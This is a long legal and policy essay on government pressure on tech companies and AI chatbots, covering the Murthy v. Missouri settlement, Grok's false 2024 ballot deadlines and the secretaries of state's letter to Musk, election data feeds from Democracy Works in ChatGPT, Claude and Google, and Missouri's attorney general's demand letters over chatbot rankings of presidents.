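But a developer may prefer to keep quiet. No platform was a plaintiff in the Missouri case, even though Alito thought the threats to Facebook were unmistakable. He explained that Facebook depended on a liability shield that Congress could remove, feared antitrust action and relied on American diplomats to protect its business in Europe. AI companies are also vulnerable to government pressure because they sell to government agencies and are subject to US export controls.

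### A government that agreed with its opponents

Senator Eric Schmitt, who had filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general, called the settlement a "massive win". His office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) wrongly claims that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. Under the decree, nobody should treat it as evidence or an admission, except where its text explicitly says otherwise.

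DiResta (2026) reports in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that Missouri's current attorney general also said the decree "acknowledges" censorship by the Biden administration. She points out that the relevant passage of the decree only repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, and that two of the three subjects it lists, the Hunter Biden laptop story and the 2020 election, predate that administration. DiResta has an interest in the dispute as a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, but the text of the decree supports her.

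Her main criticism is that the government "wanted to lose". Parties to a settlement normally give up something they might have won, but the new administration already agreed with the plaintiffs' account, which Trump's order had stated as fact. Two of the plaintiff doctors had withdrawn from the case to join the government. Jayanta Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, and Martin Kulldorff, who took a job in the health department, withdrew less than two weeks before the signing. Louisiana's attorney general thanked President Trump, whose administration was the opposing party, in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*

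The government reached similar settlements in other cases. It settled with Children's Health Defense, which had sued in 2023 with its then chairman, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later joined Trump's cabinet. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in *Berenson v. Biden*, over claims that officials had induced Twitter to suppress a user's speech, and said it was carrying out Trump's order. DiResta also describes an April settlement with The Daily Wire and other plaintiffs that goes further than the Missouri decree. It bars the State Department from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech, and the ban is not limited to named platforms.

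*The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory*, published on the technology policy site Techdirt, goes further than DiResta. It argues that the decree allows everything officials had actually done and bans only what the Supreme Court found no evidence of. The first claim is fairly accurate for the CDC and CISA, since paragraph 24 would permit most of what they sent to platforms. The second overstates the ruling. The majority found that the plaintiffs hadn't tied the platforms' restrictions on them to officials, and it never decided whether the White House had made unlawful threats, though three justices thought it had.

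Some of the plaintiffs' sympathisers were disappointed too. The Federalist's *With Missouri v. Biden Settled, It's Time for Censorship Reparations* (2026) called the decree a victory but "not a total one", because it protects only the plaintiffs. The Brownstone Institute's *A Free Speech Victory, Sort of* calls the concessions "decorative" and compares them to a promise not to steal a neighbour's car. It also warns that CISA could go back to forwarding reports after ten years, but the decree doesn't forbid this now, and threats will still be unconstitutional when it expires.

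Volokh, who advises the group that represented two of the plaintiffs, told McFarland that the settlement was a win, even if it came about because Trump was "on their side". He attributes its narrow scope to a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that courts should generally protect only the people who sue. The decree isn't binding precedent, but he expects later plaintiffs to cite it.

That ruling may explain why the decree protects so few speakers, but it doesn't explain why so few officials are bound by it. The government kept the White House and the FBI out of the agreement, and plaintiffs who trusted the current president had little reason to insist on including them. The decree runs until March 2036, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, so for about seven of its ten years the plaintiffs will have to rely on it under later presidents, whose White House staff it doesn't bind.

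## Five secretaries of state and Grok's false ballot deadlines, 2024

President Biden ended his campaign for re-election on July 21, 2024, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Murthy*. Within hours, X's own chatbot, Grok, was falsely answering that ballot deadlines had already passed in nine states. If that had been true, no new Democratic candidate could have appeared on the ballot in those states. Officials from five of the states later wrote an open letter to Elon Musk, and X added a link to an official voting site.

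### Ten days of a wrong answer

Grok answered, "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election," and listed nine states. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reported that Grok had called Vice President Kamala Harris ineligible. The answer quoted in the letter doesn't mention Harris, but readers could easily infer from it that she was ineligible.

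Biden wasn't yet the official nominee, so his name wasn't on any state's ballot. The fact-checkers Jindal and Sherman (2024), in *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed*, compared the list with state law and with what election offices told them, and found these deadlines:

| State | Deadline for the party's nominee | Signed the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | August 23 | No |
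| Indiana | September 10 | No |
| Michigan | August 26 | Yes |
| Minnesota | August 26 | Yes |
| New Mexico | August 27 | Yes |
| Ohio | September 1 | No |
| Pennsylvania | August 27 (state sends names to counties) | Yes |
| Texas | August 26 | No |
| Washington | August 20 (provisional nominee accepted) | Yes |

Outdated training data can't explain the mistake. Alabama and Ohio had recently moved their deadlines, but even the old dates, August 15 and August 7, were still weeks away. Gallagher (2024), in *X's Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election*, reported that Grok cited an X post a conservative pundit had published that Sunday. Grok did look something up, but it used a partisan's post instead of a state website. It isn't clear where the pundit got the list. If it came from Grok, the chatbot was citing its own mistake. Grok's joking "Fun Mode" gave the same list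 and suggested that late candidates travel back in time.

Only paying X users could use Grok, so most people who saw the claim probably saw it in other people's posts. The secretaries said it reached millions of people but gave no source for the figure. By July 23, an Instagram post had repeated the list and credited it to Grok, and Jindal and Sherman rated the post false.

Alabama's secretary of state publicly announced the correct deadline on the day Biden withdrew, and the secretaries of state of Indiana, Michigan and New Mexico announced theirs the next day. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, said his staff tried to report the error to X but couldn't reach a media representative, and that they got "the equivalent of a shoulder shrug". Their attempt came no later than July 25, when Gallagher's article appeared.

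Two Engadget articles disagree about who received X's reply, "Busy now, please check back later". Gallagher's earlier article reports that Engadget received it, while the later *X's Grok chatbot now directs election queries to Vote.gov* reports that Simon's staff did. The earlier version is more likely to be correct, since NewsGuard (2024), which rates news sites, got the same automatic message from X's press office that August.

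Grok went on giving the false answer until July 31.

### The request and the response

The letter is dated August 5, five days after the correction (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Simon, a Democrat, organised it. Three other Democrats signed it, Jocelyn Benson of Michigan, Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico and Steve Hobbs of Washington, as did Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, a Republican. CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* (2024) called the group bipartisan and recalled that Schmidt had refused to support Donald Trump's attempts to interfere with the 2020 results in Philadelphia. But The Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024) pointed out that Josh Shapiro, a Democratic governor who was then a leading candidate to be Harris's running mate, had appointed him.

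Simon had approached his counterparts in all nine states, and four didn't sign, so a sceptic could see the letter as Democrats helping their candidate. But the nine offices didn't disagree about whether Grok was wrong. Of the four that didn't sign, the secretaries of Alabama and Indiana had publicly confirmed their deadlines, and the Ohio and Texas offices had answered the fact-checkers' questions.

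The secretaries wanted X to "immediately implement changes" to Grok and to direct people who asked about US elections to CanIVote.org, the voting information site of the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS). ChatGPT already did this under a partnership between OpenAI and NASS, and the secretaries cited this in their letter as an example to follow. KARE 11 (2024) reported that X confirmed to Simon's office that it had received the letter but gave no reaction.

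On August 21, X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada told Simon's office that Grok would now show a notice before its answers to election questions, sending users to Vote.gov for reliable, current information. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot*, noted that the secretaries had asked for a different site. The federal government runs Vote.gov in partnership with the Election Assistance Commission and CISA. The five secretaries welcomed the change and called both sites trustworthy. The difference was small for voters because both sites lead to state and local election offices, but X had chosen a federal source over the one state officials run.

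### What made X act

The private contact doesn't seem to have achieved much by itself. Grok was still giving the false answer nearly a week after Simon's staff tried to reach the company. Their message could still have contributed to the eventual fix, since someone at X may have passed it to the engineers. Simon told The Washington Post that X delayed correcting the mistake "after it knew that the information was false".

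Publicity is a more likely cause of the correction. Fact-checkers, the Minneapolis Star Tribune and Engadget all covered the error between July 23 and 25, and reporters who asked X for comment also alerted it to the problem. But another six days passed before the correction. Grok was drawing on posts from X, where more and more people were stating the right deadlines, so its answer might have improved without anyone at the company stepping in. WHYY's *Secretaries of state urge Elon Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024) reports that X didn't respond to the Associated Press. Without the company's account, these explanations can't be told apart.

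The published letter came too late to cause the correction, unless X had heard that it was coming, but it probably led X to add the notice. X's executive reported the change to the office that had organised the letter, and a link to an official voting site was nearly what the secretaries had asked for. The Minnesota Secretary of State announced that X had acted "after a request from several Secretaries of State", though the office had an interest in taking credit. X was also getting bad press that month for Grok's fake political images, but a link to voting information would not have addressed those complaints.

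Simon also hoped that speaking out would make any social media company less likely to refuse or delay a correction before November. It's hard to say whether he succeeded, because nobody can count the delays that didn't happen.

### A request or a threat?

Courts weigh an official's wording, authority and mention of consequences, along with the recipient's reaction. The letter's wording is firm, but it is still an appeal. The secretaries "urge" X to act, remind Musk that he wanted the platform to be the world's most accurate source of information, and add, "We hope that you live up to this mission." The comparison with ChatGPT was plainly meant to embarrass him, which officials are allowed to do. *A chatbot spread falsehood about WA elections* (Cornfield, 2024) quotes a blunter, separate statement from Hobbs. He said owners of social media platforms "must take responsibility", which included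 stopping their own AI from generating false information, but he didn't say what would happen if they refused.

The letter didn't mention any penalty, investigation or law either. The secretaries didn't ask X to remove the pundit's post or anyone's screenshots, so their letter, unlike California's report about Rogan O'Handley's tweet, didn't put a user's speech at risk. They were disputing a date with the company that had published it, and anyone could check the correct date.

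X's reaction doesn't suggest fear. The company took more than two weeks to add the notice, and it chose a different website from the one the officials had requested. A frightened company would more likely have complied sooner and in full.

Authority is the factor least favorable to the secretaries. They run elections and have little regulatory power over a social media company or its chatbot. But Benson was also investigating America PAC, a political group backed by Musk that supported Trump. The group's website had offered to help people register to vote, then collected personal details from users in battleground states without sending them to a registration site. *Benson opens inquiry into Musk-related PAC* (Pluta, 2024) reported that Benson's office would refer any violations to Michigan's attorney general. The state Republican Party called the inquiry "a wild goose chase".

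Under *Vullo*, officials may not use even a genuine violation as leverage over speech, and Musk's lawyers could have pointed out that one of the five people asking him to change Grok was investigating his political group. That coincidence is far from enough to show a threat. The inquiry followed a CNBC report about the website, and the letter didn't mention the inquiry. If Benson had hinted that the inquiry might go away once X fixed Grok, she would have done what Vullo allegedly did with Lloyd's. She could have avoided the question by leaving her name off the letter, or by stating in it that the inquiry was separate and that X's response wouldn't affect it.

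A court would very probably treat the letter as lawful persuasion. The secretaries asked for more than California had asked of Twitter, since they sought a standing policy instead of action on one post, but their letter was no more coercive.

### The same request, changed

If the secretaries had sent the same message privately, the legal answer would hardly have changed, because California's message to Twitter was also private and the Ninth Circuit upheld it. But outsiders would have had to rely on the two sides' accounts to know whether the officials asked only for a correction and a link, as they do for the earlier contact by Simon's staff. A private message is still the sensible first step when a false deadline is spreading, because it can take minutes to send and the office can publish it afterwards. But the office shouldn't offer to keep quiet if the company complies, which is the bargain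 Lakier would forbid.

The same letter from an attorney general would be harder to judge, because an attorney general can investigate and sue. "X has the responsibility" could sound like the start of a legal complaint, and "immediately" like an order. The letter would probably still be lawful if it didn't mention consequences, but one carelessly worded sentence could change that. The risk would have been greater in Michigan, where the attorney general might soon have had to decide whether to act against Musk's PAC.

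Attorneys general can help without writing to the company. On July 22, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, joined Benson in a public statement explaining how presidential candidates get on the ballot. The statement gave voters and reporters the correct information, and X was free to use or ignore it. An attorney general who believes that a company has broken the law should open a case on that ground, without offering to drop it in return for a different answer from its chatbot.

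If Grok had claimed that fraud was widespread in the five states, the same secretaries might have asked X to change the answer. O'Handley's tweet made a similar claim about California, and the state's request was lawful, so a polite letter without a threat would probably be lawful too. It would be much less proper than the letter about deadlines, because the secretaries would be defending their own record, three months before an election, on a question that can't be settled by checking a statute or calendar. They could reasonably send X their audit results and ask it to have Grok link to them. But if they asked X to stop Grok from reporting the accusation, they would be asking a company to protect them from criticism.

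The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a memo predicting possible lawsuits in some states if Biden didn't run. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk to do more* (2024) called this claim false, and an election lawyer called the memo's analysis "utterly faulty". But a bad legal argument can still lead to a lawsuit, and Jindal and Sherman wrote that Republicans might file challenges. Officials could confidently correct a wrong deadline in Grok's answer, but they had no comparable authority over a prediction about litigation.

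Washington's deadline was less simple than it sounded in the letter. State law required certification by August 20, two days before the Democratic convention ended. Secretary of State Hobbs's office said it would accept a provisional nomination, as it had for both parties in 2020. Grok was wrong that the deadline had passed, but the assurance that Democrats could still change their candidate depended partly on how Hobbs's office read the law. A good correction would have given the date and explained the provisional nomination, so that X could check both.

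### What the notice left alone

The notice appeared before Grok's answer and didn't correct anything in it. It appeared only if the user's question included election-related terms, and it wasn't added to screenshots already on other platforms. The Brennan Center had called such links "far from sufficient" earlier that month, although it thought companies that used them were doing better than X. Grok still made many mistakes about voting rules in the 2026 tests.

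The notice also didn't seem to affect Grok's new image generator, which was producing fake pictures of the candidates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, tried 60 prompts for questionable election images, including one for a brawl in a polling place with a voting booth on fire. Grok rejected none of them, Business Insider reported. ChatGPT refused to make a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box, according to Connecticut Public (2024). In NewsGuard's test, Grok accepted a request for a photo of Trump addressing hundreds of cheering Black supporters, while two rival image generators declined.

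The secretaries' letter hadn't asked for limits on images, and such a request would have been harder to justify. A fake photo of a burning polling place could frighten voters, but it could also illustrate a novel or a joke. An election office can say whether a polling place is open, but it has no special authority to decide which invented pictures of politicians a company should let people make.

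## Official voting data in ChatGPT and Claude through Democracy Works, 2026

X added a link to an official voting site only after Grok had misled voters and five secretaries of state had publicly complained. Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all arranged to show voters checked information, each getting at least some of it from the nonprofit Democracy Works. Election offices give Democracy Works their dates and polling places, and the companies get the data from the nonprofit, so no official has to ask a company to change an answer.

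### From an election office to a ChatGPT answer

If a state sets an earlier deadline for requesting a mail ballot, its election office updates the state website but doesn't need to contact OpenAI, because Democracy Works employs researchers who look for such changes. According to Democracy Works' *Our Research*, they check state and local election sites, phone and email officials, and follow bills in every state. For local elections, they also read the minutes of council meetings.

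The researchers compare the new deadline with a second official source if they can find one, then put it through two rounds of quality checks. State election offices review the entries for elections at state level and above, partly so the wording matches the terms their voters know. Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data* explains that staff may work out a date from state or local law if an office is slow to confirm it.

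The deadline then enters the Elections API, a database that other companies' software can query. According to Democracy Works' *Comprehensive Data for Thousands of Elections*, each entry cites its source and shows when staff collected, reviewed and updated it. Each entry also links to a page where voters can see the source and report a mistake, according to Democracy Works' *Elections API*.

A voter who asks ChatGPT about the deadline gets the date in the answer, with a link to an official election source. In 2024, ChatGPT sent these voters to CanIVote.org, so the feed saves them a click. The feed also works across languages, which could help with Spanish answers that leave out deadlines.

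The feed can't correct what the model writes about a date. If the entry gives the day by which the election office must receive a ballot, and ChatGPT adds that a postmark from that day is enough, a voter who follows that advice may mail the ballot too late for it to count. Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* advises developers not to let a model paraphrase or summarise the data, but also not to show raw data without context unless it directly answers the question. In a chatbot, the model usually writes that context.

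OpenAI gets election results from a different supplier, the Associated Press, a news agency that sends live vote counts to ChatGPT after the polls close in the US and Brazil. These counts are provisional, and OpenAI says that election officials remain the authority on certified results. If a user asks late on election night who won, the count may be accurate but not yet decisive, and the model could wrongly call the leader the winner.

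### Claude's banner and Google's tools

Claude's banner links to TurboVote, which uses the same Democracy Works data, but the checked information does not appear in Claude's answer itself. The sample banner Bernard examined includes a warning that the model's information may be out of date. If Claude gives the wrong deadline, the banner helps only if the voter heeds the warning and clicks the link.

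Many people won't click the banner. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) cites research showing that people are highly unlikely to click source links after reading an AI summary in search results. A banner may get more clicks because it is more prominent than a source link, but it still has to overcome the same habit. Voters may also ignore the official links in ChatGPT's answers, but they will still see the date from the feed.

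The banner also helps only if Claude.ai recognises that the question is about voting. Someone who asks whether a roommate can sign "the envelope", without mentioning a ballot, might not see it.

Google has moved from refusing election questions towards answering them with official data. In 2024, it restricted Gemini's responses to election questions and applied similar limits to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Richardson describes interactive tools for the 2026 midterms that show polling places and registration deadlines in Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app. Google says it also links directly to official resources.

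Google's connection to election offices is older and more direct than OpenAI's. More than 40 states take part in the Voting Information Project, through which Democracy Works collects official polling-place and ballot data. According to Democracy Works, people have viewed this data nearly a billion times in Google products since 2020. A Google user may see an official deadline in one part of the page and AI-written text in another. If the two disagree, the user can at least see that one is wrong, although the official data doesn't correct the AI-written text.

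### How checked data can still mislead

Changes just before an election leave the least time for checking. Democracy Works (2026) says it quickly passes on emergency changes, such as a moved polling place or longer opening hours on Election Day. A chatbot's answer can include such a change only after Democracy Works staff hear of it and the chatbot queries the database again. Democracy Works warns developers not to store its data for long because the copy may go out of date. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how often ChatGPT fetches new data.

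A researcher who works out a rule from the statute alone can miss court rulings that affect it, such as the 2025 ruling on undated mail ballot envelopes in Pennsylvania. Democracy Works says its guidance takes litigation into account. Checking its second source should also reveal many such mistakes, though this is less likely if the official websites are also out of date.

A feed can also supply a correct date for the wrong place. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gave the example of a voter in Harrison County who asks about local details without naming the state. Seven other states also have a Harrison County. Official data could make this mistake more convincing, because a West Virginian who got the deadline for Harrison County, Texas, with a link to a real Texas election site, would have little reason to doubt it. Democracy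 Works advises that chatbots ask for the user's state before answering almost any election question. The chatbot can then find the right county in the database, where every jurisdiction has its own code.

The feed doesn't cover every voting question. Its list of dates includes deadlines for registering and for requesting and returning a mail ballot, but not the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, which five of six models got wrong for Arizona in June. The answer might appear in the feed's general instructions on voting by mail, but if it doesn't, ChatGPT has to rely on the web or its memory. Democracy Works also usually covers only jurisdictions with at least 5,000 people, so voters in a smaller town can get the state's rules but may find nothing about their school board election.

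Democracy Works' candidate lists are less official than its dates and polling places. In States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), Luis Lozada, who runs Democracy Works, contrasts its feed with Wikipedia and says the feed draws on the jurisdiction responsible for the data. That is a fair description of the dates and polling places, but the candidates and ballot measures come from Ballotpedia, another nonprofit. Ballotpedia may well be more reliable than a general web search, though no election office is accountable for its lists.

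Reliance on one supplier makes all these errors harder to notice. The same Democracy Works database supplies ChatGPT and TurboVote. Google also uses Democracy Works data, and a Google service provides the organization's jurisdiction codes. A voter who checked ChatGPT's answer against the link in Claude's banner could find the same wrong date twice and take it as confirmation. The voter would need the official site for an independent check.

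The supplier's finances also vary a lot. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Democracy Works Inc* show revenue of $4.1 million and spending of $6.5 million in the nine months to September 2023, then revenue of $14.9 million in the following year. Democracy Works says no other organisation provides comprehensive, nonpartisan election data on this scale, so the companies might struggle to replace it in an election year.

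Companies can also stop using the data. In November 2024, Perplexity built an election hub using data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press. The hub drew four million page views in two days, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026, while states were holding primaries.

### Did the feed reduce errors?

Nobody has yet published a test that isolates the feed's effect. States United found no factual errors in ChatGPT's answers the previous winter, before the feed existed, so a low error rate after October 20 wouldn't prove that the feed worked. On November 2, Wilkins reported error rates of up to 48 percent, but these were for whole voter guides written by several chatbots, not answers to questions about deadlines, so they don't prove that the feed failed.

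The best test would put the same questions to the same version of ChatGPT on the same days, with the feed randomly switched on or off. Graders would check the answers for errors and omissions without knowing which were produced with the feed on. If the feed cut the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, a test with about 430 independent answers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could run this test cheaply, but outsiders can't run it because they can't switch the feed off.

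Outsiders could instead have compared answers from before and after the October 20 launch, using questions that the feed covers and similar ones that it doesn't. Suppose the error rate fell from 10 to 4 percent on the covered questions and from 10 to 8 percent on the others. The second drop would probably reflect general improvements to the model or the web, so the feed would account for about four percentage points of the first. This method is weaker than a random switch because it assumes that, without the feed, the error rate would have fallen equally on both kinds of question.

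The closest research tested a different tool, an AI voter guide based on Ballotpedia data. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Those who used the guide rated it as accurate and unbiased, and they reported a stronger intention to vote than those who used their own preferred source. But voters who rely on a guide for facts can't easily judge its accuracy. The researchers now plan to compare leading AI models with VoteMate, an assistant that uses Democracy Works data. VoteMate probably also differs from those models in its instructions and design, so this comparison won't isolate the effect of the data either.

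Democracy Works also reports that 79 percent of TurboVote users voted in 2024, compared with 64 percent nationally. The comparison is weak evidence of the effect of Claude's banner, because people who sign up for election reminders are more likely to vote anyway.

Any effect of the voting data on the midterms was probably modest. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* links to a survey in which 8 percent of US adults used chatbots for election information. Most of them had asked about candidates or issues, and a feed of deadlines and polling places helps less with those questions.

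### What an intermediary changes

An office that tells Democracy Works its deadline makes no request of OpenAI. It doesn't report an answer as false, propose new wording or ask for a post to be removed. Many offices would publish the same date even if chatbots didn't exist. A court looking for coercion would have no message from an official to the company to examine, and the company would have no reason to fear the official who supplied the date.

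The arrangement also saves work, since few local election offices could maintain a separate connection to every chatbot. Through a shared database, a small county can supply data to the same chatbots as California.

In 2020, the Election Integrity Partnership also acted as an intermediary between election offices and technology companies, but it relayed complaints about what other people had written. Democracy Works relays facts about how to vote and cites a source for each entry, so outsiders can check a date without waiting for a congressional committee to release the records.

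Officials could still try to influence the feed's wording. The feed includes eligibility rules, voter ID requirements and answers to common questions, and state offices comment on the wording. An office might press for a description that makes a rule sound stricter than it is or presents a disputed rule as settled. There is no sign that this has happened, and the researchers can compare the wording with the law. But voters would find it hard to notice, because the description would look like a neutral fact from a nonprofit.

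Errors are harder to correct when voting data passes through several organizations before it reaches voters. If a voter tells a county clerk that ChatGPT gave the wrong polling place, the mistake could be on the county's own site, in Democracy Works' database, in OpenAI's copy of the data or in a sentence the model wrote. The clerk can fix only the county's site. Democracy Works can fix its database but not ChatGPT's wording. It offers service guarantees to the companies that pay for its data, but a county clerk isn't a customer, and neither Democracy Works nor OpenAI has an official duty to reply. A public list of the right contact at each company would help clerks find someone who can fix the mistake more quickly.

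Some officials still prefer that voters come to them. Minnesota's Steve Simon, who had organised the letter about Grok, told ABC News in July that the most trusted sources are the people who run elections. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, has been wary since early 2024, when a robocall used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. His office told voters then to rely only on local election officials, the secretary of state or the attorney general, and it repeated the message in 2026. By that standard, even a correct answer from the feed is useful only for directing voters to the official link.

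Both men spoke three months before ChatGPT's feed went live, so they weren't judging it. Officials don't reject the technology, either. Scanlan thinks AI may eventually help election offices get information to voters quickly. Ohio's secretary of state has a chatbot for election officials, which a member of the office presented at a conference that July.

### What AI companies give election officials

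Companies can also influence officials. In the clearest documented case, OpenAI offers free access to cyber defence models to state election authorities and the makers of registered voting systems. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* reports that the company also briefed NASS and its counterpart for state election directors. Part of each briefing covered OpenAI's own tools. In the same announcement, OpenAI endorsed a bill that would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines on how election offices use AI.

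There is no evidence that any secretary of state has kept quiet about a chatbot's mistakes to protect such help, but that is only mildly reassuring, because such silence would leave little evidence.

According to NASS, companies also help to fund its daily operations, conferences and research by paying between $5,000 and $20,000 a year to be corporate affiliates. In return they get conference registrations, invitations to events with the secretaries and, at the higher levels, the chance to send members a paper on an issue. The programme for the July 2026 NASS conference included a four-hour evening event for secretaries, affiliates and sponsors that was closed to the press. NASS's *Corporate Affiliates* lists Meta and Microsoft, which both make chatbots, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The list doesn't show whether any of those three has sponsored an individual event.

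The American Prospect (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the $15,000 sponsors of the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of state legislators. The National Governors Association also names both companies as partners. Legislators and governors make the laws that govern AI companies and election offices, though they don't usually answer voters' questions about polling places. These sponsorships look like ordinary lobbying, and nothing connects them to the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

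Democracy Works' funding is harder to trace. In the year ending September 2024, 76 percent of its revenue came from contributions and 20 percent, about $3 million, from its services. Companies must request a price to use the Elections API, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be paying for it, but the announcement of the OpenAI partnership doesn't include the terms. The $3 million predates that partnership and includes any payments from other clients.

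Democracy Works' grants come mainly from foundations. Grantable's *Democracy Works Inc*, which collects tax filings, lists no AI company among the group's 25 largest grantmakers since 2018. The group has looser ties to the industry through Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which funded the fellow who wrote the group's guidance for AI developers. George Soros's Foundation to Promote Open Society gave the group $500,000 in 2024, which might make some Republican officials suspicious. Still, more than 40 states take part in the Voting Information Project, and many of them must have Republican governments.

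Democracy Works also has a commercial reason to be lenient with the companies that buy its data. In a public conversation with Democracy Works in September 2026, Joanna Lydgate, who leads States United, brought up ChatGPT's incomplete lists of candidates for governor. Lozada, whose feed was about to go live in ChatGPT, called this "a structural problem, not a one-time bug" and explained why models struggle to keep up with new filings. That response could reflect a supplier's caution or an expert's fair assessment.

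Campaign spending could influence secretaries of state more directly, since most are elected and some later seek higher office. An ABC News headline described the AI industry as "all in for the 2026 midterms" as regulation loomed. A large donation to a secretary's campaign would be more concerning than a conference fee, particularly if the secretary's office was also deciding whether to criticise the donor's chatbot.

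Gifts can also be risky for the giver. In 2020, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and his wife, Priscilla Chan, donated money for election infrastructure. Bernard calls the gift politically neutral, but Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it.

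## Officials who demanded different political answers from chatbots

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general warned four AI companies that their chatbots' answers about which president did most against antisemitism might break consumer law. No government office decides the answer to that question, whereas election offices set the dates they send to Democracy Works. Later in July President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop buying "woke" AI, and in October a senator told Google to shut down a model that had invented an accusation against her.

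### A ranking of presidents

In June 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about the results on July 9. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the six chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Donald Trump last and that one had refused to answer. He found Trump's ranking hard to understand because Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, had signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish relatives.

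Missouri Attorney General Bailey's office was inconsistent about which chatbots had ranked Trump last. Its press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, but not Copilot. If only three did, one of the office's two lists is wrong, and Microsoft may have received a complaint about an answer that Copilot never gave.

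The letters relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which bans false advertising and other deceptive business practices. Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a biased chatbot would deceive its users. He added that the companies might lose a federal "safe harbor" if their chatbots were biased. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’: State AG challenges Big Tech’s chatbots* (2025), a sympathetic account, identifies this as Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

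The warning about Section 230 doesn't fit the complaint very well. In the press release, Bailey's office contrasted platforms that host other people's content with companies whose AI creates its own. By that reasoning, a chatbot's answer would not be protected by Section 230 whether it ranked Trump first or last.

Bailey asked whether the companies had ever designed their algorithms to disfavour people because of their politics. He also asked for all documents about "down ranking" or suppressing any input to produce a curated response, and all records of the training data, weighting or design that had led a chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably. The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, points out that this could include almost every document about training a language model. Bailey's office told companies to get in touch if they needed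 more than 30 days. It asked for "voluntary compliance" in the letter but called it a "formal demand letter" in the press release.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or didn't answer when Platformer asked about the letters. No lawsuit followed, according to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* by FIRE, a free-speech group. FIRE thinks the threat must have put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't cite an answer that changed. Catherine Hanaway has since succeeded Bailey.

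### The case for the letters, and the replies

Bailey could have made a better argument, which is that a state may punish a company for lying about its product. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to disfavour one party, customers would not get what the company had promised, and they would have little chance of finding out. The line in Grok's public prompt protecting Trump and Elon Musk showed that this could happen. At a more secretive company, the proof would be in internal files, so an attorney general would have to ask for documents before knowing whether to sue. Bailey also never explicitly asked anyone to move Trump up the list.

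That argument would justify an investigation into hidden instructions, but Bailey offered little evidence of any. He quoted no advertisement in which Microsoft promised neutrality, and described in his own words what consumers are supposed to believe about chatbots. His main evidence of deception was that he disagreed with a ranking. He asked for records about unfavourable treatment of Trump and named no other living politician. In the press release he called the answers a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President", so a company that read these statements would know which ranking he preferred.

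Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law doesn't entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how a company's product ranks the president. This follows from *Vullo*. Bailey's letters look much worse on the factors that courts weigh than the letter five secretaries of state sent Musk about Grok. Bailey could take the companies to court, he named the law he might use, and he was objecting to a political opinion. No court has ruled on his letters, but the companies would have had a strong claim.

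Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". She also thought Bailey might not be aiming to win in court. He could publish any internal emails that showed employees criticising conservatives, to embarrass the companies into changing their policies. In her view, the legal rule matters little if companies would rather appease officials than fight them. Companies do have an incentive to appease them, because a fight with a state attorney general could last for years.

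When a company doesn't challenge government pressure, the person whose speech it removed can sometimes sue. *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* (Calvert, 2026) describes a case about a Facebook group that shared sightings of immigration agents in Chicago. In April 2026 a federal judge found that two former Trump administration officials had probably coerced Facebook into removing the group, violating the rights of the woman who ran it. She could show that her own group had been removed, but the chatbots' rankings of presidents had no outside author who could sue if a developer gave in to Bailey.

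Bailey knew the law on jawboning unusually well, since Missouri had led the *Murthy* lawsuit. He cited that case in the letter to Microsoft as a reason to distrust chatbots. The decree that later settled the case does not restrict Missouri's own attorney general.

### Why a ranking can't be corrected like a deadline

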